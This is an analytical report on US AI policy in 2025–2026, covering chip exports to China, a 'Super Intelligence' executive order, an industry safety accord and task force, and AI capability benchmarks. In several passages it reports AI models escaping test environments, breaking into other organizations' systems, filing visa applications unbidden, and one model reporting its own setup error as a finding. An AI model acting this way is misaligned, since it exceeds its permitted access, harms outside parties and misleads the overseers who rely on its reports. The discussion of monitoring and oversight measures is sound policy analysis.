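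Policy on chip exports to China changed direction several times. Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, had designed the H20 to comply with Biden's limits on sales to China. The administration stopped H20 exports in April 2025, a month after Anthropic had asked for tighter control of that chip. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration let exports resume in July after intense lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The government then said it would take 15 percent of the revenue from sales of the H20 and a similar chip made by Nvidia's competitor AMD.

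The next concession was much bigger, because the H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 by the measure that American regulators use. After a summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 the government began to consider applications one by one, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The United States would take 25 percent, this time as a tariff.

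Few of the chips reached China at first. On July 14, 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of the H200 (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). China had introduced its own import licenses. In August it approved the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent. Each company had an American-licensed allowance of up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of it outside the mainland (James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026)).

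Sales then grew quickly. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said without giving a reason that the company had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

Two days later, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published details of the license applications. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and the Commerce Department had approved more than 879,000, or about a quarter (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority* (2026)). The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, both on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. The department had granted the approvals within six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*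 (2026). Approved chips have not necessarily been delivered, however. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number approved.

That same week, the administration tightened the rules on data centers outside China, where Chinese companies had been renting American chips. The controls on physical shipments did not clearly prevent such rentals. A new rule, in force since November 19, requires a license to supply chips to any data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers already serving such companies have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies.

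"Significant" starts at a fairly low level. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in the figures it works with. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit figures, so

1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 units for each chip, and 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the somewhat higher precision developers commonly use for training, 760 of these chips running at full theoretical speed would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. The threshold therefore covers clusters much too small to train a frontier model in a useful amount of time. The Commerce Department was restricting China's use of AI broadly, including many uses unrelated to a race to train the first AGI.

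In the same document, the department formally rescinded most of Biden's Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Its new license requirement for five countries revives part of that rule's approach on a smaller scale. Sales of the most advanced American chips to China remained illegal throughout (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The House had also passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators had proposed letting Congress review licenses for advanced chips.

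By the standards set out at the start, this record is mixed. The ban on the best chips fits the hypothesis that officials still assumed AGI was near, while the H200 sales fit the hypothesis that they had abandoned that assumption, if they allowed the sales for the sake of market share.

### Dependence against a head start

Huang argued that selling China less powerful chips was good for American security because it would keep China from developing alternatives and make it depend on the United States. Axios reported that he largely convinced Trump and Lutnick. Programmers who write AI software for Nvidia's chips use Nvidia's own tools and would have to redo much of their work to switch to Huawei's chips. Krishnan had pointed out that each sale also takes revenue from Huawei. If China still needed American chips in ten years, the United States could pressure it more easily.

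Trump applied similar reasoning to the rest of the world. In July 2025 he ordered a program to export complete packages of American AI and made it US policy to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries." He also wrote in the order that AI would shape growth and security "for decades to come."

The US can keep China dependent on American chips only if China cooperates, and China's leaders have evidently understood the plan. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that the more influential people in Beijing wanted to wean the country off Nvidia's chips altogether. China's import licenses fit that aim, because officials can use them to let in enough American chips to help Chinese AI companies without taking too many customers from Huawei. James thought Nvidia's H200 chip had arrived too late for the company to win back the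 Chinese market.

The critics' strongest argument is about timing, and Dario Amodei made it in a January 2025 essay. He thought that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, and that building it would take millions of chips. If China could not get those chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while, and they might be able to turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. On this view, nobody who expected decisive AGI soon would sell China the chips. The sales might hold China back in 2032 by taking revenue from Huawei, but an H200 delivered in 2026 can be used to train a model the same week. Cutting off supplies later would not help much, because the chips already in China would keep working.

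The scale of the sales makes this argument more serious. Nvidia and AMD asked to sell 3.4 million chips, which is in the range Amodei had in mind, and even the 879,000 approved are not far below it.

Still, his argument applies only to someone who believes both that AGI is near and that a short lead in AGI is decisive. Sacks had argued in his "Goldilocks" post that several companies would stay close together at the frontier. An official who accepted that could expect AGI in 2028 and still support selling H200s, because China would get AGI only a few months later anyway and the sales would at least earn Nvidia money. Other officials might think that the best American chips already gave the United States a large enough lead. The sales are therefore better evidence against a belief in a race to AGI than against a belief that AGI is near.

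### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Here *B* is the belief that AGI may well be near and decisive, held firmly enough to shape policy, and *E* is a decision that the government made. Then

P(*B* given *E*) = P(*E* given *B*) × P(*B*) ÷ P(*E*),

where P(*E*) is the overall chance of the decision, counting both governments that hold the belief and governments that do not. All the numbers that follow are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.

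Suppose that 50 of 100 governments in Washington's position believe AGI is near. A government with this belief has a 20 percent chance of selling advanced chips to China, while one without it has a 60 percent chance. The second figure is well below 100 percent because many officials oppose the sales for ordinary military reasons. Then 10 of the 50 believers and 30 of the 50 others sell chips. Of the 40 governments that sell, 10 hold the belief, so learning that a government sold chips should lower the estimated probability that it believes AGI is near from 50 to 25 percent.

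A push to build data centers is weak evidence that a government believes AGI is near, because almost any government would want one. If half of 100 governments hold that belief, and 90 percent of believers and 80 percent of the others would make the push, then 45 of the 85 governments that make it are believers, or about 53 percent. Stargate's $500 billion doesn't change this result, because an enormous project that a government would have supported anyway is weaker evidence than a small one it would have supported only if it expected AGI soon.

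| Evidence | Chance if the belief is held | Chance if it is not | Estimate, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales to China | 20% | 60% | 25% |
| Data center push | 90% | 80% | 53% |
| Both | 18% | 48% | 27% |

The last row multiplies the chances together, which is valid only if the decisions are independent once the belief is fixed. That is doubtful, because a president who wants to please the technology industry will probably approve both data centers and chip sales, whatever he thinks about AGI.

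The estimate depends on the ratio between the two chances, which people can reasonably disagree about. Someone who thinks believers would almost never sell might put their chance of selling at 5 percent, which would lower the estimate to about 8 percent. The estimate would fall only to about 45 percent for someone who chose 50 percent because they thought a believer could easily accept Huang's argument.

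### Trade, lobbying and divided agencies

Trump had strong reasons unrelated to AGI to sell chips to China. China supplies most of the world's rare-earth magnets, which American car and weapons factories need, and it restricted exports of them in 2025. Lutnick linked the resumption of H20 sales that July to a deal on magnets. The H200 decision followed a summit with Xi. When Trump left for another meeting with Xi in November 2026, at which they would also discuss AI, he said that acting on chips could cause "a blow-up with China" (Waldvogel, Cook and Lerman, 2026, *Nvidia turmoil exposes growing rift inside Trump's White House*). China's foreign ministry responded to the new rule within a day by promising "necessary measures" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports*).

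Trade pressure makes chip sales more likely whether or not a government expects decisive AGI, so the sales are weaker evidence of what it believes. Suppose trade pressure raises the chance of sales to 50 percent for a government that expects decisive AGI and to 70 percent for one that does not. The sales then lower the estimated probability that the government expects decisive AGI from 50 percent to about 42, rather than to 25. The estimate should still fall somewhat, because a president who was sure that AGI would settle the contest with China within three years would look hard for something other than chips to trade, such as lower tariffs.

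Revenue is a less plausible motive for the government. If it collected its full 25 percent on the $2.4 billion that Nvidia sold in one quarter, it received $600 million, a trivial amount in the federal budget. The sales matter more to Nvidia, which spent months lobbying for them.

Lobbying explains who pressed for the decision but not why the administration agreed. The sales are evidence of what officials believed about AGI only if Huang won because they found his argument about dependence convincing, rather than because Trump liked him. That argument suits a long contest much better than a short one. Officials had heard the opposite case from Anthropic in March 2025, along with its forecast, and Amodei kept making it in public, but they chose Huang's. However, Anthropic was soon on bad terms with the administration for other reasons, so its failure to persuade officials is weak evidence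 that they considered and rejected its forecast.

Administration officials also disagreed about whether to act against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips to China. Trump approved action three times in 2026, in May, in August and on November 5, and the Commerce Department delayed each time, six people told Axios. The main target was Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers. At the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Rubio, Hegseth and the trade representative wanted to act, but Lutnick warned that doing so would start a trade war. Trump telephoned Elon Musk for advice, and Musk sided with the majority.

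The Commerce Department denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick, but the split was public by then. Bessent said that other officials had pushed for restrictions and that "Commerce has the pen" (Lotz, *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, 2026). When the Commerce Department issued the rule on remote access, it took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, took this as a sign that the department had resisted the rule to the end. Kessler had meanwhile pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

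Inferring one belief from these decisions is therefore risky. The approvals of 879,000 chips mostly reflect the views of the Commerce Department, and the November rule reflects those of the Treasury and the National Security Council. Trump could have settled the disagreement but chose not to. "You can't say either is wrong or right," he told reporters on the day the rule appeared. He would probably have been less relaxed if he were convinced that China was a few hundred thousand chips away from AGI, though he may also have been saying what suited him on the way to meet Xi.

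The arguments officials used with one another may be more revealing than the outcome. In these accounts of the dispute, Lutnick talks about a trade war, his opponents reply that China is already waging one, and Trump talks about not insulting China. Nobody says that AGI is two years away and that the chips could decide who gets it first, which would have been the strongest argument available to Bessent's side if its members believed it. The accounts are secondhand and concern a smuggling scandal, so someone may well have made that argument without reporters hearing it, but it evidently wasn't what persuaded the president.

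In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 because of what the model could do to computer networks. Two months later, the H200 chips it had licensed began to reach Chinese companies, which could use them to train similar models. Both decisions make sense if officials thought Mythos 5 was dangerous but saw the chips as ordinary goods. A government planning for AGI would have been at least as worried about the chips, because they help determine which models China will have next.

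## The 2026 dispute over AI risk and the “super intelligence” order

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon echoed him, according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026). Alarm had been growing for weeks, since OpenAI reported that experimental models had broken out of their test environments, reached the internet and coordinated an attack on Hugging Face. Amodei's call made it less convincing to dismiss the forecast that AGI was near by pointing out that AI companies profited from it, as doubtful officials could in 2025.

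The administration had to respond quickly and in public. But its response is hard to interpret as evidence of what it expected from AI, because Trump had good reasons to calm people down whatever he thought about AGI. The midterm elections were seven weeks away, and data centers had become a major issue in them. The warnings had pushed down stock prices, and Xi Jinping was about to visit the White House.

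### "I am the Hoax Buster"

On September 14, Trump published six posts on Truth Social. He called the idea that AI would "take over, consume, and destroy the World" a hoax even wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia or "the Global Warming Scam." He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." The same day, he spoke by phone to Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles, and Trump told the audience over the speaker that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

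Trump's denial of the danger leaves open how capable he expects AI to become. He may think AI will never be able to take over, or he may expect it to be immensely powerful and still do what people tell it. His other remarks that month fit the second view somewhat better. He insisted that the United States must not lose the AI race to China. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that on September 29 he also vowed not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Someone who expected AGI could have said that, but so could a politician promoting an investment boom, and Trump gave no date.

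He also questioned the companies' motives. He accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and asked why AI firms would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy." David Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" connected with the election season and the growing threat from open-source AI. Sacks had also described a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Vance had expressed a milder suspicion in Paris in 2025, saying that dominant companies might ask for safety rules that benefited themselves.

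Trump's complaint is hard to reconcile with Sacks's explanation. If regulation would bankrupt Anthropic, it would be a strange way for the company to protect itself from open-source competitors. Sacks's suspicion is more plausible on its own, because large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a start-up, but a rule that protects an established company can also reduce a real danger.

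Anthropic's preparations to sell shares to the public make its motives even harder to judge. In its leaked prospectus, the company warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Companies list a wide range of risks in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weaker evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believed than Amodei's call to slow down is.

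### The split in the administration

Trump's advisers disagreed about what to do. Curi reported in October that Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had privately encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews of new models. Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition among frontier companies. The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out* described panic inside the administration over the apocalyptic warnings, while Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) described a quiet split and an unworried president. Both outlets were relaying other journalists' reporting, and "panic" may be too strong.

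Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's position is less clear. He had resisted action against companies suspected of diverting chips to China, but his department managed the model reviews that Wiles and Bessent supported.

None of these accounts describes anyone basing an argument on when AGI would arrive. Bessent had enough reason to want oversight without such a forecast, because the Treasury is responsible for protecting the financial system and the newest models were very good at finding flaws in software. Wiles had to think about voters who were turning against data centers. On the other side, Michael could have expected AGI in 2028 and opposed regulation so that the United States would build it first. The officials evidently disagreed about how dangerous AI was and what the government should do about it, but they may not have disagreed much about how fast it would improve.

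Wiles later left her post. She had spent eight months as the White House's "undisputed AI wrangler," coordinating the agencies that worked on AI policy, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy*. By late November Stephen Miller was chief of staff (McDonald-Gibson 2026, *Everyone in the White House hates everyone else. The result*). The White House announced its first deadlines for AI companies' safety controls in December, even after Wiles had left, so other people in the administration must have wanted some oversight too.

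### Why "Super Intelligence" is not a forecast

On September 29, two weeks after his "hoax" posts, Trump signed an executive order titled "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence." It requires the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI," and not to "acknowledge" the older terms, according to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026). The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but agencies do not have to rewrite existing ones.

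Trump's order applies the term "Super Intelligence" to whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter. *AI by any other name?*, Dickey's legal analysis for privacy professionals, called the immediate change linguistic. In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best human minds in virtually every field. By the standard set out earlier, official texts that named superintelligence in this sense would suggest that the administration had come to believe more strongly in near-term AGI, but the order does not use the term that way.

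The White House fact sheet on the order also used the new name for the previous administration's policies, calling them "SI policies," although few people would say that Biden was regulating superintelligence.

Trump gave his reasons in the order's opening, writing that the latest models go far beyond copying or automating separate parts of human thinking, and that their continuing improvement marks "a new era of Super Intelligence." The passage implies that he expects further progress but doesn't specify how much or how soon. He also described the systems as amplifying human ingenuity, which is close to the Action Plan's promise that AI would complement people's work.

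Politics explains the name at least as well as any view about the future. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico's description of the order as an effort to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development." Trump also seems to dislike the word "artificial." On December 4 he said that AI was "not artificial, it's super," then added that it might sometimes be "too super" and called for a little care. That is a milder attitude to risk than he had shown in September, though two offhand sentences are weak evidence.

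The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to write into law. The definition could be much better evidence than the name. If it required AI to outperform people at most cognitive work, officials would have to decide when a system had passed that level and what to do then. If it repeated the existing definition of AI, it would confirm that the term was only a label.

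Agencies adopted the new term unevenly. On October 2 the government's AI.gov site used "AI" 45 times. By October 29 it had become SI.gov and no longer used the old term. But Giella found in December that half of the 12 science projects listed in an Energy Department announcement still included "AI." Trump called people who kept using the old term "the enemy," while California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep it. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said Congress would reserve "SI" for a frontier language model that had reached or come close to superintelligence.

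The new name makes it harder to discuss superintelligence in the usual sense. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently warned that superintelligence was coming soon and that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times smarter than humans. A federal official raising that concern in a memo would now have to explain that they did not mean Super Intelligence in the official sense. For the same reason, we cannot tell what the writers of government documents expect by counting mentions of superintelligence after September 2026.

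### The accord with six companies

On the day he signed the order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six companies. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, listed the executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk for xAI, and Huang of Nvidia. They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

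1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that problems get fixed.

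The arrangement resembles how banks manage financial risk, with several groups checking one another's work. It creates no new legal requirements. Trump called the accord "morally binding," compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing." The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start." Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership.

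Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office and helps lead Trump's AI task force, thought self-policing could be stronger than it looked. According to Curi, he and other officials believed that outside audits and reports to boards had serious consequences under securities law that could rival those of traditional regulation. The idea is presumably that directors who receive a written warning about a dangerous model will find it hard to tell investors later that they knew of no problem, which could give them a strong incentive to act. But securities law protects investors, and a model might harm millions of other people without reducing the value of its developer's shares.

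Companies may also fail to act on internal warnings. On the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported that, months before OpenAI's models started breaking into other organizations' computers, executives had dismissed safety concerns raised by people inside the company. An independent auditor might have made those warnings harder to ignore, if the auditor had learned of them and the board had listened.

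Unlike the Action Plan and Lutnick's instructions to CAISI, the accord explicitly covers AI that acts on its own. It asks companies to monitor alignment and to stop models from breaking into systems by themselves, which brings back part of what Biden's officials had wanted to test. It also applies during training, so it should cover models that a company never releases. But companies do their own monitoring of those models and do not have to tell the government what they find.

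The change followed a series of incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar failures. Because these failures had already happened, an official could ask companies to prevent them without relying on any forecast of AGI.

The accord originally had no dates. On December 3, the White House announced deadlines after officials met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set them out:

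| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

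Companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum standards are due, and there is no deadline for finishing the audits. The board committees are due at the same time as the standards they will presumably review, so they may have little to assess at their first meetings. These are reasonable first steps for companies building a control system from nothing, but a government expecting AGI within a year or two might also have said what a company must do if an audit goes badly.

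### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. His vice chairs are Michael, Kupor and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The leadership includes one of the officials most wary of regulation. Clayton once headed the Securities and Exchange Commission, which may help explain the administration's interest in auditors and boards.

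The Force's first action was to tell companies to report and immediately fix any "rogue behavior" by AI models acting on their own (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). This was a response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, a model that Anthropic was testing submitted visa applications. Gold called the instruction a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. The Force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

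A month earlier, Trump had called the idea that AI would take over a hoax. Now his task force was asking companies to report AI that was out of their control. The two positions are technically compatible, because a model that files a visa application is far from able to take over the world. But people who study loss of control worry about such incidents partly because the same failure could be much more serious in a more capable model. If the Force shares that reasoning, it has gone further than the president in acknowledging the risk, but it may instead see each incident as an ordinary product defect.

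The duty to report is also narrower than the one Trump revoked in January 2025, because the Force wants reports of failures after they happen, not advance notice of large training runs. That helps officials learn how current models fail, but gives them less warning of a big advance in capabilities.

On October 15 the Force held its first official meeting and adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period that should end around February 12, 2027. According to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), it commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology, a group of outside experts. The report is to cover three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability."

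In an interview with Curi, Kupor defended the lack of binding rules. He said the worst thing officials could do was to "assume a static set of knowledge" and write regulations that had unintended consequences. This argument depends on rapid progress. If AI were levelling off, as some had concluded after GPT-5 in 2025, a law written in 2026 would still make sense in 2030. Kupor therefore seems to expect AI to change quickly, though that could mean anything from better office software to AGI. His argument also supports flexible rules better than it supports no rules, since Congress could require reports from companies and let an agency update the details every six months.

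Kupor said the Force had an obligation to show Americans "that this is good" while taking their "anxieties" and concerns seriously. He also said everyone in the administration agreed with the president that "we need to win." He thought AI regulation might end up divided among several federal agencies, but said it was too early to know what the Force would recommend.

### Talks with China

Trump's strongest argument against slowing AI development was that China would not slow down. Vance had said much the same in 2025 when Ross Douthat asked him about a pause. An agreement with China could remove that objection, so the talks between Trump and Xi in the autumn of 2026 might have shown whether the administration would accept limits on AI if China did too.

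After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, Axios reported. In a *60 Minutes* interview recorded on November 6, Trump said Xi was "all in to SI, as I call it." He said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not put the country "in a deep second position," according to Inside the Suits. This was more accommodating than his claim in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president.

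The two leaders met again in Shenzhen later that month. Trump said afterward that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that China, in its account, said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control." Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

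Unwritten promises are hard to enforce, particularly when they cover software that neither side can inspect. It is also unclear what Bessent's version would forbid, since even an officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a computer's advice is still involved in the decisions. A channel for discussing incidents is more practical. If an American AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might mistake it for an attack, and a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. That danger already exists with the AI of 2026, so the channel would be worth having even if AGI never arrived.

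A government that expected AGI within a few years and wanted limits shared with China would need much more than this. The two countries would have to agree on which training runs or abilities the limits covered and how each could check the other's compliance. Neither government has announced any such agreement so far.

### Planning for stronger AI, or managing the alarm?

Between September and December, officials may have started to plan for AI far more capable than today's, or they may have been trying to reassure the public and limit the damage from hacking without thinking much further ahead.

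The main evidence that officials were planning ahead is their choice of subjects. Alignment, rogue behavior and control of models are central concerns for people who expect AGI, and they were largely missing from the administration's AI policy a year earlier. Kupor also assumed rapid change when he argued against fixed rules. The Force's report is supposed to evaluate risk as well as respond to the last incident, and its section on model control could cover systems that don't exist yet.

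The timing favors the other explanation. Each measure followed a publicized failure or a wave of public concern, and the accord came two weeks after Trump had tried to dismiss that concern as a hoax. At the December meeting, officials and the companies repeated the government's assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography did not present "an immediate and widespread threat," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Such reassurance is a normal part of handling a security problem. Neither the accord nor the deadlines addressed what would happen to jobs if AI could do most cognitive work, which is one of the first questions anyone expecting that would ask.

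Both explanations can be partly true, since officials differ and one measure can serve several purposes. But a wish to manage the alarm explains more of what happened with fewer assumptions, including the voluntary terms, the early deadlines for visible steps such as hiring auditors, and the new name. The White House has not publicly sought information about models that companies keep for their own use, or decided in advance what level of ability would require action. One would expect it to have done both if it had been planning for AGI.

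The Force's recommendations in February could change this assessment. For example, a proposal to make companies report when AI begins to do most of their research would be hard to explain as public relations, because it would make little sense unless officials thought this might happen soon.

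## How the forecasts behind each position compare with AI progress

AI has advanced enough since 2025 to test many of the forecasts that officials, companies and critics made that year. Most were too vague to score as stated, so the table gives a checkable version of each. A claim is "undecided" if it still has time to come true or if there is too little evidence to judge it. Trump's term ends on January 20, 2029, so forecasts about his presidency have just over two years left.

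| Whose claim | Version that one can check | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buchanan | Broad AI systems, better than people at some things, exist by January 2029 | Borne out |
| Buchanan, who doubted it himself | AI can do almost any cognitive task by January 2029 | Undecided |
| Anthropic | "Powerful AI" exists by January 2029, perhaps as early as late 2026 | Undecided |
| Marcus | AGI will not arrive by early 2028 | Undecided |
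| Krishnan | AGI was not imminent in August 2025 | Borne out if "imminent" means within a year; otherwise undecided |
| Sacks | Leading models have similar scores | Borne out on benchmarks, less clearly on real work |
| Sacks | Companies keep overtaking one another | Borne out |
| Sacks | Models have different strengths | Borne out, but the differences are small |
| Sacks | No rapid takeoff | Right about August 2025; undecided since then |
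| Vance | AI will never replace people | Contradicted for some tasks, undecided for jobs |
| Action Plan | Frontier models bring new cyber risks "in the near future" | Borne out |
| Action Plan | They bring new risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Undecided |

### Freelance projects and office work

Exam-style tests are a poor guide to whether AI can do a job, because real work is messier and companies can train models on similar questions. The Remote Labor Index is a better guide. It gives AI agents 240 self-contained projects from the freelance market, in 23 fields including architecture, data analysis and video animation. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and nearly $600 per project. An agent passes only if its finished work meets the standard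 a client would expect from a professional.

When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent passed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 percent. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2, equivalent to about 99 projects. Some of the increase came from how the models were run. The July tests used better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high-effort setting. But clients care about the finished work, and the share of projects that passed rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months.

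Epoch AI also gave models tasks from its own employees' work and got a less impressive result. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded the output against the same requirements they would use for a colleague. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. The models may have met the easy requirements, so the score doesn't show how close they are to replacing the staff. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low token limit for the models it was testing that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, and then reported these failures as a key finding about the models.

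In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82 percent, but none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. This result slightly understates their abilities, because Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do on the first try.

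The two tests are compatible because a freelance project comes with a brief and the necessary files, while Epoch's tasks often require an employee to work out what matters and what a good result would look like.

### How the definition of AGI changes the verdict

Buchanan's main forecast, that "extraordinarily capable" systems would arrive during Trump's presidency, came true about two years before his deadline. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, according to the newsletter Latent Space. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model also scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, at roughly 40 minutes a task. Buchanan had also agreed that AI might replace people in "key parts" of demanding jobs, and the freelance projects suggest that it now can.

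Whether AGI has arrived depends on how it is defined. Latent Space reported in September that Greg Brockman of OpenAI thought it had. In November, Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, defined AGI as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer. He judged Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. He also noted that his definition leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one of many tasks.

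Buchanan's definition, "almost any cognitive task a human can do," is stricter, and Fable 5.2 doesn't meet it because it fails all of Epoch's tasks. It also falls short of Anthropic's "powerful AI," which would have to match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the strictest definition. It requires AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the economically useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labor.

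People can therefore agree about what Fable 5.2 can do and still disagree about whether AGI is here, "almost" here or decades away. This disagreement is another reason for governments to plan around particular abilities.

### Are the leading companies still close?

Sacks's observation about clustering still held 14 months after he made it. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on October 23, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind with a score of 166.

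Anthropic then pulled ahead on November 9, when Fable 5.2 scored 174, beating the previous record of 169, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. That five-point gap is more than noise, since Epoch put the probability that GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99 percent when their scores were only about three points apart. On the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, while GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 each scored about 21 percent. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 only weeks before Fable 5.2. If Anthropic could open that gap in a few weeks, OpenAI might close it nearly as fast.

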